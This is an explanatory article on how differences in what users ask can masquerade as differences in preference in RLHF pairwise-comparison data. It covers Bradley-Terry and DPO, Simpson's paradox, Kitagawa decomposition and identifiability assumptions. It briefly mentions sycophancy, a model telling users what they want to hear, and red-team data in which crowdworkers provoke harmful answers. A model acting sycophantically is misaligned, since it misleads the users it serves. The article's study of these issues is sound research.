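# Prompt-type confounding in preference data: when differences in what users ask look like differences in what they prefer

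## What does a pairwise comparison record, and who chose the prompt?

In a pairwise comparison, a person sees two responses to the same prompt (the question or request given to a language model) and chooses the better one. AI developers use large collections of these choices to learn what people want and to train the models behind chatbots. But people differ in what they ask as well as in which responses they like. When users write their own prompts, a difference in what two groups ask can look like a difference in what they prefer. For example, a programmer and a person going through a divorce may have the same taste in answers but leave very different records because they ask about different things. This problem is called prompt-type confounding. Statisticians use "confounding" to mean that a third factor, here the kind of person, affects both the prompt and the choice that follows.

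Developers rely on such choices because nobody has written a formula for a good response that a computer could optimise. People find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, as Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Training on these choices is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It became widely known with ChatGPT and is now one of several stages in training a commercial model. Other stages teach the model to follow instructions, or to solve problems whose answers a program can check. RLHF mostly shapes style and subtler preferences that are hard to measure, so it is the stage where differences between groups of users are most likely to matter.

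### From one choice to a training example

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to sleep better and gets two responses. One is a single sentence recommending a regular bedtime, no caffeine late in the day, and a dark bedroom. The other is a formatted plan with numbered steps for tonight and a list of daily habits. The person picks the plan. The developer then stores a four-part record, which Cai and Li (2025) write as (x, y₁, y₂, z) in *Users as Annotators*. Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the responses, and z is 1 if the first response won and 0 if the second did.

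The record doesn't include how strongly the person preferred the winner. Some early RLHF projects let people grade the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, but Lambert notes that they still reduced the grade to a win or loss before training. The record also doesn't give the reason for the choice or show that the winner was correct, since the winner only had to beat the response beside it. None of the record's four parts identifies the person who judged or the person who wrote the prompt, although a company may keep account details elsewhere.

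To turn wins and losses into a general measure of quality, developers need some model of how people choose. Nearly all start from the one that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(y preferred to y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))

The left-hand side is the probability that a person picks response y over response y′, given the prompt x. On the right, r(x, y) is the reward, a number for how good y is as a response to x. Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. If the sleep plan has a reward of 1.5 and the single sentence has 0.5, the difference is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that about 73 people in 100 pick the plan. Equal rewards give 50 in 100, and a difference of 3 gives about 95. People who share the same rewards can therefore still choose differently, and the model treats those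 differences as noise.

Only the difference between the two rewards matters, so rewards of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same 73 per cent. More generally, *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that adding any quantity that depends on the prompt alone to the rewards leaves every predicted choice unchanged. A comparison ranks only two responses to one prompt. It does not show whether the sleep plan is better than an answer to a coding question, and choices about code reveal nothing directly about which sleep advice a person would like.

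A reward model is a language model altered to output one number, the estimated reward, for a prompt and a response. For each record, the training program subtracts the rejected response's score from the chosen response's score and computes a penalty, or loss, of −log σ(difference). If the plan scores 1.5 and the sentence scores 0.5, the loss is 0.31 when the person chose the plan and 1.31 when the person chose the sentence. Training adjusts the model to minimize the total loss over all records. If many people had judged this pair and 73 per cent had picked the plan, a score difference of about 1 would fit best.

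Real data seldom contain that kind of repetition. On Arena, a public website used chiefly to rank models, visitors send a prompt to two models and vote on the responses. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) looked at pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes and found that more than 99.9 per cent of the prompts for a given pair occurred only once. With data like these, a reward model has to estimate what people would choose on one prompt from what other people chose on other prompts. The estimate can then depend on who asked what, even if every vote is sincere and careful.

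Once the reward model is ready, the developer uses its scores to train the language model, called the policy because it assigns a probability to each possible response. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the sequence OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. People first wrote example answers for the system to imitate, then ranked its outputs to provide training data for a reward model. Reinforcement learning then made the policy more likely to produce high-scoring responses. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the starting model, because a reward model is accurate only for responses like those in its training data.

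Rafailov and colleagues showed that the separate reward model is unnecessary. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses the fact that, for the best policy under that penalty, the reward equals β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Here π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to the response, π_ref(y | x) is the probability under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The extra term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other, so the Bradley-Terry formula can use the policy's own probabilities. In practice, DPO raises the probability of chosen responses and lowers that of rejected ones, relative to the starting model. It trains on the same records as a reward model, so any confusion in those records reaches the policy with either method.

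### Who picks the prompt and who judges

The four-part record looks the same however a developer obtained it. The three common ways of collecting it differ in whether the judge had any role in choosing the prompt.

| Source of the prompts | Who picks the prompt | Who judges the responses |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to paid annotators | The developer, often from requests that other people once sent | The annotator |
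| Written by paid annotators | The annotator, within the task instructions | The same annotator |
| Sent by users of a deployed product | The user, for the user's own purposes | The same user |

InstructGPT's labellers mostly judged responses to assigned prompts. Ouyang and colleagues took most of the prompts from customers who had tried OpenAI's models in a web interface, with no more than 200 from any one customer account, and some from the labellers themselves. They used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model. A team of 40 hired contractors supplied the labels, so most of the prompts came from different people than the preferences did. The OpenAI team acknowledged that the result reflected a specific group of people, mostly their labellers and researchers.

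NVIDIA took its prompts for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) from ShareGPT and WildChat, two collections of chatbot conversations, and required three to five independent annotators for each item. Collecting several judgements of the same prompt can reveal disagreement between annotators, though NVIDIA's final label averages only the three scores that agree most. The instructions also varied with the type of request. Annotators had to consider comments and coding style when judging code, and mark down responses in the wrong language when judging multilingual prompts. Assigning prompts to annotators breaks the link between what people ask and what they prefer only if the assignment ignores who the annotators are. Sending all the medical prompts to doctors, for example, may be sensible, but it restores a link between the type of prompt and the preferences of the people judging it.

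In the second arrangement, annotators write the prompts. Meta asked its Llama 2 annotators to write a prompt before judging the responses, according to the survey *Decoding Alignment* (2025). *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier and more revealing case at Anthropic. On one task, crowdworkers asked for ordinary help, such as editing a document, and picked the more helpful and honest response. On the other, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful response. A developer has to reverse the labels from the second task before combining them with those from the first. Even then, almost all the judgements about harm come from hostile prompts and almost all the judgements about helpfulness from ordinary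 ones. Anthropic often invited workers on the hostile task to switch to the helpful one, so this split came from the task a worker was doing and not necessarily from any lasting difference between two groups of people.

In the third arrangement, users judge responses to their own prompts. OpenAI, for example, occasionally shows a ChatGPT user two responses to the same query and asks the user to choose one. Cai and Li see an advantage in this, since users know their own questions better than a hired annotator does, and their prompts cover subjects that annotators may never have encountered. The drawback is that a platform cannot control what its users ask or require them to judge the same thing twice.

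Cai and Li try to filter out careless users by generating one response with a stronger model and one with a weaker model, then inferring how attentive each user is from their choices. But those choices also depend on the user's prompts. A user who picks the stronger model's response 60 per cent of the time may be fully attentive but ask questions on which the stronger model is only slightly better. The user may equally be clicking mostly at random (an attentiveness of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1) but asking questions on which the stronger model always wins. Cai and Li cannot distinguish these cases from the choices alone. For their main analysis, they assume that the stronger model's average win rate is the same for every user, which would hold if all users drew their prompts from the same distribution. They call this assumption mild. It is plausible for users who ask about similar topics,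 but much less so for all the users of a general chatbot. Where it fails, they suggest grouping users or taking the prompts into account.

Outsiders can rarely tell which arrangement lies behind a commercial model. According to Lambert, professional workforces produce the data for the most popular models, while products also collect choices from users, sometimes for training and sometimes only for evaluation. As of 2026, he knows of no open model whose developer released all of its human preference data along with its collection methods. Researchers also haven't settled whether the same person should write the prompt and judge the responses, a question Lambert traces to John Schulman, one of the InstructGPT researchers. Separating the roles may reduce sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, but it makes long conversations hard to collect because someone has to choose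 a response before the next message can follow.

### Users, prompts and preferences

A user type is a group of users with the same preferences, whether or not the developer can observe who belongs to it. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives each type u its own reward function, r(x, y; u), and applies the Bradley-Terry formula within each type. Standard RLHF and DPO assume that one reward function serves everybody. Two types have a preference difference when they judge the same pair of responses to the same prompt differently. If one type's rewards are 1.5 for the sleep plan and 0.5 for the sentence, and another type's are the reverse, 73 per cent of the first type and 27 per cent of the second pick the plan.

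A prompt type is a category of request, such as coding or personal advice. The prompt distribution P(x | u) gives each prompt's share of all the prompts sent by users of type u. Prompt types summarize this distribution only roughly. When contractors sorted the InstructGPT prompts by use, 45.6 per cent fell under "generation", 12.4 per cent under open questions and 11.2 per cent under brainstorming. "Generation" can cover both a bedtime story and a sales letter, so two groups may send equal shares of a prompt type and still ask quite different things within it. Groups that judge every pair alike can also have different overall win rates because they ask about different things, so a difference in prompts does not imply a difference in preferences.

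The same trait often affects both what a person asks and what they prefer. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives an example with a population of medical experts and people with no medical training. The experts are more likely to ask about niche topics, which a language model tends to answer with complex responses full of jargon. Because of their work, the experts are also more inclined to prefer such detailed responses. Expertise therefore affects which prompt a person sends, which in turn affects the responses they can choose from, and it separately affects which response they choose.

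The example is hypothetical and does not draw on measurements of actual doctors. Suppose a developer finds that technical responses win most comparisons on specialised medical prompts. Such questions may call for technical answers whoever asks them, or the people who ask them may like technical answers in general. If the first explanation is right, a patient's daughter who asks about a rare drug interaction should get the technical response. If the second is right, she would probably be better off with a plain one. Choices by people like her on the same prompt would help show which explanation is right, but the data contain few of them because such people seldom ask the question. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe the case as a violation of unconfoundedness, the assumption that nothing unobserved influences both what a person is judging and how that person chooses. If the developer assigned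 prompts at random, the experts would still prefer technical responses, but their expertise would no longer determine which questions they judged.

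## How can groups with the same preferences appear to disagree?

The medical experts described by Kobalczyk and van der Schaar differ from other users both in what they ask and in what they like. A difference in what people ask can by itself make two groups appear to disagree. Suppose a developer wants to know whether user groups A and B differ in their taste for long answers. The developer compares the percentage of times each group picks the longer of two responses.

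Each group's overall percentage is an average of its rates on different types of prompt, with more weight on the types it sends more often:

R(u) = Σₖ s(k, u) × p(k, u)

Here R(u) is the share of all comparisons in which group u picks the longer response, s(k, u) is the share of the group's prompts that are of type k, and p(k, u) is how often the group picks the longer response on those prompts. The sign Σₖ means that the products are added up over all types.

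Suppose there are only two types of prompt, coding and advice. Both groups pick the longer response 30 per cent of the time on coding, where people often just want the working code, and 80 per cent of the time on advice, where they often want the reasons too. The groups differ only in what they ask. Coding makes up 80 per cent of group A's prompts and 20 per cent of group B's.

- Group A: 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 80 = 24 + 16 = 40 per cent
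- Group B: 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 80 = 6 + 64 = 70 per cent

The two groups have the same preferences, and B's overall rate is 30 points higher only because B submits a different mix of prompts. If the developer concluded that B likes long answers and lengthened everything B receives, B's coding answers would get worse, because B picks the shorter response on 70 per cent of coding prompts.

The gap appears because the groups send different shares of each prompt type and the longer response wins more often on one type than on the other. With two types and equal preferences, the gap is the difference in shares multiplied by the difference in win rates, here 0.6 × 50 = 30 points. Collecting more comparisons would make the 40 and the 70 more precise but wouldn't remove the gap. Both figures correctly predict how often each group will pick the longer response as long as its mix of prompts stays the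 same, but they don't measure preferences.

Comparisons between whole datasets have the same problem. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) measured how closely human choices track traits of a response, on a scale from −1 to 1. Verbosity scored 0.16 in Arena votes and between 0.30 and 0.37 among MultiPref's human annotators. MultiPref's annotators may like long answers more, but the difference could also arise because the two datasets contain different prompts and responses.

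### When the overall rates point the wrong way

Now suppose that B actually likes long responses less than A does, while the prompts stay the same. B picks the longer response 10 per cent of the time on coding and 60 per cent of the time on advice, 20 percentage points below A on both.

| | Coding: share of prompts | Coding: longer response wins | Advice: share of prompts | Advice: longer response wins | Overall |
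|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80% | 30% | 20% | 80% | 40% |
| Group B, same preferences as A | 20% | 30% | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| Group B, likes long responses less | 20% | 10% | 80% | 60% | 50% |

B's overall rate is now 50 per cent, still 10 points above A's. Someone who looked only at the overall rates would conclude that B likes long responses more, even though B likes them less on every type of prompt. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, after Edward Simpson, who described it in 1951.

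The classic case is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, for autumn 1973. *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell, 1975) examined 12,763 applications. The university had admitted about 44 per cent of the men and 35 per cent of the women, or 277 fewer women than equal rates would have produced. Since each department largely made its own decisions, the researchers looked for the departments responsible. Of the 85 they could test, only four showed a statistically significant bias against women, and six against men.

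The apparent bias against women arose because they tended to apply to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. Women made up almost two-thirds of the applicants to English, for example, but only 2 per cent of the applicants to mechanical engineering. Bickel and colleagues calculated how many women each department would have admitted if it had accepted women at the same rate as its applicants overall. The total was about 1,433, but the university had admitted 1,493. After allowing for department, they found a small bias in women's favour.

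Another way to make the correction is to give both groups the same mix of departments. Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, did this for six departments with 4,526 applicants. These departments had admitted 45 per cent of the men and 30 per cent of the women. Weighting each department by its total number of applicants changed the rates to 39 per cent for men and 43 per cent for women. One department shows why the change was so large. It admitted 62 per cent of its male applicants and 82 per cent of its female applicants, but it received 31 per cent of the men's applications and only 6 per cent of the women's. Not every department admitted women at a higher rate, so the reversal at Berkeley is less uniform than in the coding-and-advice example.

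Bickel and colleagues also invented two departments to isolate the mechanism. "Machismatics" admits half its applicants and "social warfare" admits a third, both regardless of sex. If 400 men and 200 women apply to machismatics, and 150 men and 450 women apply to social warfare, the university admits 45 per cent of the men and 38 per cent of the women. The arithmetic is the same as in the example where A and B have equal preferences, with departments in place of prompt types and admission in place of picking the longer response.

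The comparison with Berkeley is limited because applicants only chose a department, and other people decided whether to admit them, whereas a chatbot user chooses both what to ask and which response is better.

Overall rates can also hide a real disagreement. Suppose B never picked the longer response on coding and picked it half the time on advice. B would then be 30 points below A on both types, yet its overall rate would be 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 50 = 40 per cent, the same as A's. Opposite differences can also cancel when two groups have identical prompts. If both groups ask for coding and advice equally often, one with rates of 30 and 80 per cent and another with rates of 50 and 60 per cent will both have an overall rate of 55 per cent. Bickel and colleagues gave a similar warning about their own corrected total, which would be zero if one department favoured men and another favoured women by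 the same number of places.

### How to divide a gap into two parts

In 1955 Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist and demographer at the University of Chicago, published a method for dividing the gap between two overall rates. Demographers wanted to know, for example, how much of the difference between two populations' death rates came from their ages and how much from different risks at the same age. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, set out her formula. For the gap between B and A, it has two parts:

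composition effect = Σₖ [s(k, B) − s(k, A)] × [p(k, A) + p(k, B)] / 2

preference difference = Σₖ [p(k, B) − p(k, A)] × [s(k, A) + s(k, B)] / 2

For each type of prompt, the composition effect is the difference in how often the two groups send it, multiplied by the average of their choice rates on it. The preference difference is the difference in their choice rates, multiplied by the average of their prompt shares. Summed over all prompt types, the two parts always add up to the observed gap. The calculation below is for the version of the example in which B likes long responses less.

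| Prompt type | Difference in share (B − A) | Average choice rate | Composition effect | Difference in choice rate (B − A) | Average share | Preference difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | −60 points | 20% | −12 | −20 points | 50% | −10 |
| Advice | +60 points | 70% | +42 | −20 points | 50% | −10 |
| Total | | | **+30** | | | **−20** |

B's prompts raise its overall rate by 30 points and its preferences lower it by 20, which leaves the observed 10-point difference. The calculation uses only the shares and the rates, so a company could publish those figures and let outsiders check the result without releasing any conversations. Both groups must send some prompts of each type (the overlap condition), because a group that never asks about coding has no choice rate on coding.

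The answer is unambiguous here because B differs from A by the same 20 points on both types. Suppose instead that B matches A on coding, at 30 per cent, but picks the longer response on 60 per cent of advice prompts against A's 80. B's overall rate is then 54 per cent, 14 points above A's. Kitagawa's averages divide this gap into a composition effect of +24 points and a preference difference of −10. An analyst could also compare the groups as if both sent A's prompts. Only 20 per cent of those are about advice, so the preference difference would be −4 points. If both sent B's prompts, it would be −16.

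All three figures are correct, but they measure slightly different things. Kitagawa also gave a version with three parts, which here come to +30 for composition, −4 for preferences and −12 for the interaction between them. The interaction is negative because B has the lower rate on the type of prompt it sends most. When differences vary this much between prompt types, reporting the rates for each type is more informative than relying on a single total.

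Economists use a more general method based on regression, named after Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder, who each published a version in 1973. Oaxaca and Sierminska show that it gives the same result as Kitagawa's method when the outcome is yes or no, the explanatory variables are categories and the regression is an ordinary linear one. The regression method can also handle numerical variables, such as prompt length.

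### Which effects of the prompt cancel

Since the part of the reward that depends on the prompt alone drops out of every comparison, it may seem odd that the mix of prompts can matter. The reason is that a prompt can also change how much better one response is than the other. To see the difference, split the reward into three parts:

r(x, y) = a(x) + b(y) + c(x, y)

The first part, a(x), depends only on the prompt. Someone who enjoys talking about travel may be happier with any answer about travel. The second, b(y), covers qualities of a response that are worth the same on every prompt, such as correct spelling. The third, c(x, y), covers qualities whose value depends on the prompt. Subtracting the reward of the other response gives:

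r(x, y) − r(x, y′) = b(y) − b(y′) + c(x, y) − c(x, y′)

The prompt-only part is gone, but the interaction between prompt and response remains. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue that prompts rarely have a purely additive effect, and give conciseness as an example. People want a summary to be more concise than a piece of creative writing, although either can be too short or too long. A simple reward function for this is r = −k(z − γ)², where z is the response's conciseness, γ is the ideal conciseness for that kind of task, and k sets how quickly the reward falls as z moves away from γ.

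Suppose conciseness runs from 0 to 10, the ideal is 8 for a summary and 4 for a story, and k is 0.05. One response scores 7 and the other scores 3. For a summary, the rewards are −0.05 and −1.25, a difference of 1.2, so the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that people pick the more concise response 77 per cent of the time. For a story, the rewards are −0.45 and −0.05, and the prediction falls to 40 per cent.

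The difference between the two rewards is k(z − z′)(2γ − z − z′). The γ² term, which depends only on the task, appears in both rewards and cancels. The task still affects the choice because γ remains, multiplied by the difference in conciseness. If everyone shares these tastes, a group that asks for summaries 80 per cent of the time will pick the concise response in about 70 per cent of its comparisons, while a group that asks for stories 80 per cent of the time will pick it in about 47 per cent.

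Prompts can also produce a composition effect by changing which responses are on offer. Suppose every extra 100 words adds 0.5 to the reward, whatever the prompt. If the two responses typically differ by 100 words on coding and by 300 on advice, the longer one wins 62 per cent of the time on coding and 82 per cent on advice. Each word adds the same amount in both cases, so the reward has no interaction between prompt type and length. An analyst could account for this by recording the difference in words, not just which response was longer.

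There is some evidence of real interactions. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed PRISM, a dataset in which people rated responses from up to four models to the same opening prompt from 1 to 100. Unlike pairwise choices, ratings contain the prompt-only part, because a person may give high marks to every answer on a favourite subject. The researchers removed this part by comparing responses only within the same conversation.

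Across 1,396 participants, a response one standard deviation longer received about 5.6 more points, after adjustment for other features and for the model that wrote it. This difference was about 1.7 points larger in conversations on controversial topics. Refusals and disclaimers usually lowered a response's score by about 2.1 points, but the reduction was about 1.2 points smaller on those topics. The effect of response length also grew by about 1.4 points with each standard deviation of prompt length. People may want a fuller answer when they write a fuller question, or people who write long prompts may prefer long answers in general.

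### Why broad categories leave some of the composition effect in place

Sorting prompts into types removes the composition effect only if the groups send the same mix of prompts within each type. Bickel and colleagues similarly had to assume that men and women applying in the same field were equally well qualified, and they acknowledged that this was not true everywhere. Their data was already divided by department, but an analyst of chatbot data has to decide how to divide prompts into types.

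Take the case in which B matched A on coding but picked the longer response on only 60 per cent of advice prompts, against A's 80. That looked like a preference difference on advice. But "advice" may cover both personal problems and practical tips, such as how to remove a stain. Suppose the prompts divide like this:

| Prompt type | Share of A's prompts | Share of B's prompts | Longer response wins, in both groups |
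|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 80% | 20% | 30% |
| Personal problems | 15% | 20% | 90% |
| Practical tips | 5% | 60% | 50% |

The two groups now have identical preferences on all three types, yet their overall rates are still 40 and 54 per cent, and their rates on advice as a whole are still 80 and 60. B picks the longer response less often on advice only because three-quarters of its advice prompts ask for practical tips, compared with a quarter of A's. Kitagawa's formula gave a composition effect of +24 and a preference difference of −10 with two categories. It gives +14 and zero with three, because the −10 came entirely from differences in prompts within the advice category.

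The same problem affects decompositions in other fields. *Decomposing mental health inequities*, an analysis of ethnic and gender disparities in the UK, notes that the part of a gap left unexplained by observed characteristics also includes the effects of unobserved factors. Similarly, in preference data, the figure labelled "preference difference" is whatever remains after the analyst has accounted for the chosen categories. It can overstate disagreement, or understate it if a broad category hides a genuine difference in preferences.

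Narrower categories reduce this error but leave fewer comparisons in each one. Bickel and colleagues found that some departments had so few female applicants that their admission rates were worthless as evidence. Testing many categories also produces some differences by chance. The Berkeley department with the strongest bias against women had a result that chance alone would produce 69 times in 100,000. But across 85 departments, the chance of finding at least one result that extreme was about 57 in 1,000.

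Very narrow categories cause a different problem, because people often put their preferences into the prompt. Someone who likes long answers may add "explain in detail" to every question. If an analyst treats prompts with that phrase as a separate type, both groups may well pick the longer response equally often within that type, and the decomposition will then count the gap between the groups as a composition effect. This is consistent with the definition of a preference difference, even though the group that adds the phrase more often does want longer answers.

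## When can data separate preferences from what people ask?

Kitagawa's formula requires overlap, meaning that both groups send some prompts of every type. Suppose instead that group A asks only about coding and picks the longer response 30 per cent of the time, while group B asks only for advice and picks it 80 per cent of the time. One explanation is that everyone likes short answers to coding questions and long answers to requests for advice, so the groups differ only in what they ask (the shared-preference account). Another is that A likes short answers and B likes long ones, whatever the prompt (the fixed-preference account).

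| How often the longer response wins | A on coding | B on advice | A on advice | B on coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 30% | 80% | no data | no data |
| Shared-preference account | 30% | 80% | 80% | 30% |
| Fixed-preference account | 30% | 80% | 30% | 80% |

Both accounts fit the data perfectly. They differ only in what they predict for A's choices on advice and B's choices on coding, which the data doesn't include. This matters when someone in A asks for advice, because the two accounts imply answers of different lengths. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind wouldn't show which account is right, because those choices would still be missing.

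No statistical test can reliably distinguish the shared-preference account from the fixed-preference account, because each possible dataset has the same probability under both. Suppose a test reports "shared preferences" with probability q when the shared-preference account is true. It must then report the same result with probability q when the fixed-preference account is true. Its error rate is therefore 1 − q in the first case and q in the second, so at least one of these is 50 per cent or more.

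Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove this for a related problem, in which people split evenly between two responses to one prompt. Half of them may always prefer one response and half the other, or everyone may be choosing at random. Asking the same people again separates these cases, because people with settled preferences repeat their answer and random choosers contradict themselves half the time. Repeating questions wouldn't help with A and B, because asking A about coding twice doesn't show what A prefers on advice prompts.

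Many other accounts also fit the data, because A might pick the longer response on advice at any rate from 0 to 100 per cent, and so might B on coding. The extreme values in Kitagawa's formula put the preference difference anywhere from −25 to +75 points, with the composition effect making up the rest of the 50-point gap. Because this range includes both negative and positive values, the data don't show which group likes long answers more.

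Economists have a similar problem when they know what people bought but not which products they considered. The same purchases may reflect what people like or only the options they had. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) describes how to address this by restricting the model with assumptions or collecting richer data. Both approaches are available for preference data too.

### What a dataset must satisfy

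A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it. To determine when preferences are identifiable, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar use the potential-outcomes framework that statisticians apply to drug trials. The treatment is a prompt with two responses, and the outcome is the person's choice between them. The potential choice L(x; y, y′) is 1 if a person shown prompt x would choose response y over y′, and 0 if they would choose y′. Every person has a potential choice for every combination of prompt and responses, including those they never see. Three assumptions allow an analyst to estimate these missing choices from other people's choices. Each assumption has a version for users who share some characteristic or objective C, such as medical expertise or a concern with safety.

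| Assumption | Among all users | Among users with C = c |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The recorded choice L equals L(X; Y, Y′) | The same |
| Unconfoundedness | L(x; y, y′) is independent of (X, Y, Y′) | L(x; y, y′) is independent of (X, Y, Y′), given C = c |
| Positivity | 0 < P(x, y, y′) < 1 | 0 < P(x, y, y′ given c) < 1, also called overlap |

Capital letters stand for the prompt and responses that a person actually saw, and small letters for any particular ones. If the assumptions hold among all users, then:

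E[L(x; y, y′)] = E[L | X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′]

The left-hand side is the share of all users who would pick y if they saw this combination. The right-hand side is the share who did pick y among those who saw it. Positivity means some people saw it, unconfoundedness means their preferences are typical of everyone's, and consistency means their recorded choices are the ones they would make if they saw this combination.

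Consistency fails when something outside the record affects the choice. Anthropic's crowdworkers picked the more harmful response on one task because the instructions told them to, so their records would be misleading without the instructions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar mention that people may also systematically value the response on the left of the screen more highly, in which case a developer should record the position or randomise it.

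Random assignment of prompts and responses guarantees unconfoundedness, but self-written prompts usually violate it, as in the medical example. Suppose a service has 1,000 users, of whom 100 are medical experts and 900 are laypeople, and that 60 of the experts and 40 of the laypeople ask a specialist question. The experts who asked pick a technical response over a plain one 70 per cent of the time, and the laypeople who asked pick it 50 per cent of the time. The technical response therefore wins 62 of the 100 comparisons. But experts make up 60 per cent of the people who asked and only 10 per cent of all users. Weighting the two rates by the groups' shares of all users gives 0.1 × 70 + 0.9 × 50 = 52 per cent.

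This correction relies on the assumptions in the right-hand column of the table. The developer must know who is an expert, both groups must ask the question at least sometimes (overlap), and the people who ask must have the same preferences as the rest of their group. In the example of A and B, the developer knows who belongs to each group, and everyone within a group may well have the same preferences, but overlap fails because A never asks for advice. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give a more realistic case, based on Anthropic's two tasks, in which annotators who care about helpfulness never judge responses to provocations. In their experiments, reward models trained on such data failed to predict how these annotators would judge those responses.

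Unconfoundedness and overlap are hard to satisfy together. Dividing users by expertise, age, country and profession makes it more plausible that people within each group are alike. But it also produces narrow groups, such as young Norwegian lawyers, who may never have asked about many of the topics that matter to the developer.

Even when every assumption holds, the equation gives the share of people who would pick a response, not their average reward. Suppose the reward difference between two responses is 3 for half the users and −1 for the other half, an average of 1. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts that 95 per cent of the first half and 27 per cent of the second pick the first response, or 61 per cent overall. Someone who assumed all users were alike would infer from that 61 per cent a reward difference of about 0.45. Shirali and colleagues prove that nobody can learn the average reward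 from anonymous choices when preferences differ. Randomly assigning prompts does not fix this, because the problem comes from not knowing who made which choice.

Some methods infer user types from the choices themselves. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (2024), Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis sort annotators into hidden types and train a separate policy for each. They assume that every type has the same prompt distribution, because developers assign prompts to annotators at random. Their program can therefore ignore the prompt's probability when calculating which type a person belongs to. Ignoring it would be a mistake if people wrote their own prompts. If two types are equally common, and coding makes up 80 per cent of one type's prompts and 20 per cent of the other's, a single coding prompt makes the coding-heavy type four times as likely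 as the other. Including that information would correct the probabilities, but the program might then sort people by what they ask about instead of what they like.

Chidambaram and colleagues also show that one pairwise comparison per person isn't enough to recover the mix of hidden types, no matter how many people take part. One choice among three responses per person is enough, provided that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and response. If response length is one of those features, and each person gives it the same weight on every prompt, A's choices on coding predict A's choices on advice. But an analyst who builds the model this way has already assumed the fixed-preference account.

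### Overlap in features instead of exact texts

Taken literally, positivity requires that every prompt have some chance of appearing with every pair of responses. No dataset comes close to meeting this requirement, and on Arena almost every prompt occurs only once. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore propose a weaker requirement, based on underlying features of the texts. These include features of the prompt alone, such as its topic or the type of task, and features that depend on the response or on both, such as length, correctness and whether the response follows the instructions.

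They replace positivity with two assumptions. The first, latent sufficiency, is that the features contain everything about the texts that affects the reward. The second, latent positivity, is that every combination of features has some chance of occurring. If both hold, along with consistency and unconfoundedness, the analyst can predict choices on a new prompt from past choices on different texts with the same features. When users' objectives also affect what they ask, the analyst needs latent overlap, which means that each group of users must have some chance of seeing every combination of features.

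Latent overlap can exist between groups that never discuss the same topic. Suppose one in six of A's coding prompts asks for an explanation, and the rest ask only for working code. A picks the longer response on 80 per cent of the explanation prompts and 20 per cent of the others, or 30 per cent overall. B's advice prompts all ask for explanations, and B also picks the longer response 80 per cent of the time. If prompts are compared by whether they ask for an explanation, A and B agree on the only kind they share, which supports the shared-preference account. But this assumes that topic has no effect of its own. A might prefer long explanations of code and short explanations of everything else, and these data cannot rule that out.

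Latent sufficiency is therefore a strong assumption. Adding topic to the list of features would make it more plausible, but A and B would then no longer overlap. Analysts also rarely have a reliable list of features. A program that learns them from the data may pick up a feature that is only correlated with a real cause. Leaving out a real cause also biases the estimates for the others.

Preferences are hard to learn when overlap is weak, even if it isn't zero. Work-related prompts tend to get formal responses, for instance, so few cases show whether people want formality or just see a lot of it at work. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar calculate how rare informative cases become for two features that both raise the reward, assuming that the differences between responses in these features follow a normal distribution. The pairs that show which feature people care about more are those where the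 two features favour opposite responses. These make up half of all pairs if the differences are uncorrelated, but only about 14 per cent if the correlation is 0.9. The developer could still get the right answer, but would need much more data.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, measure this with a quantity they call connectivity. For each pair of candidate reward functions, the ratio is how far apart their predictions are on the comparisons in the training data, divided by how far apart they are on the prompts and responses that the developer cares about. Connectivity is the lowest such ratio over all pairs. It is zero if two candidates agree on every comparison in the data but disagree on those prompts and responses. The two accounts of A and B are such a pair if the reward function can depend on the user's group.

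Pukdee and colleagues calculated connectivity for four real datasets. They trained a simple reward model on 10,000 comparisons from each and tested all four models on comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general requests. They used another reward model to label the correct answers for the test. The margin in the table is the gap between the trained model's scores for two responses.

| Training data | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Margin | Test accuracy |
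|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF (mainly safety) | 0.85 | 10.5 | 74.8% |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's helpfulness and harm data) | 3.30 | 10.8 | 74.0% |
| UltraFeedback | 8.96 | 11.3 | 82.2% |
| SHP | 15.14 | 8.8 | 78.4% |

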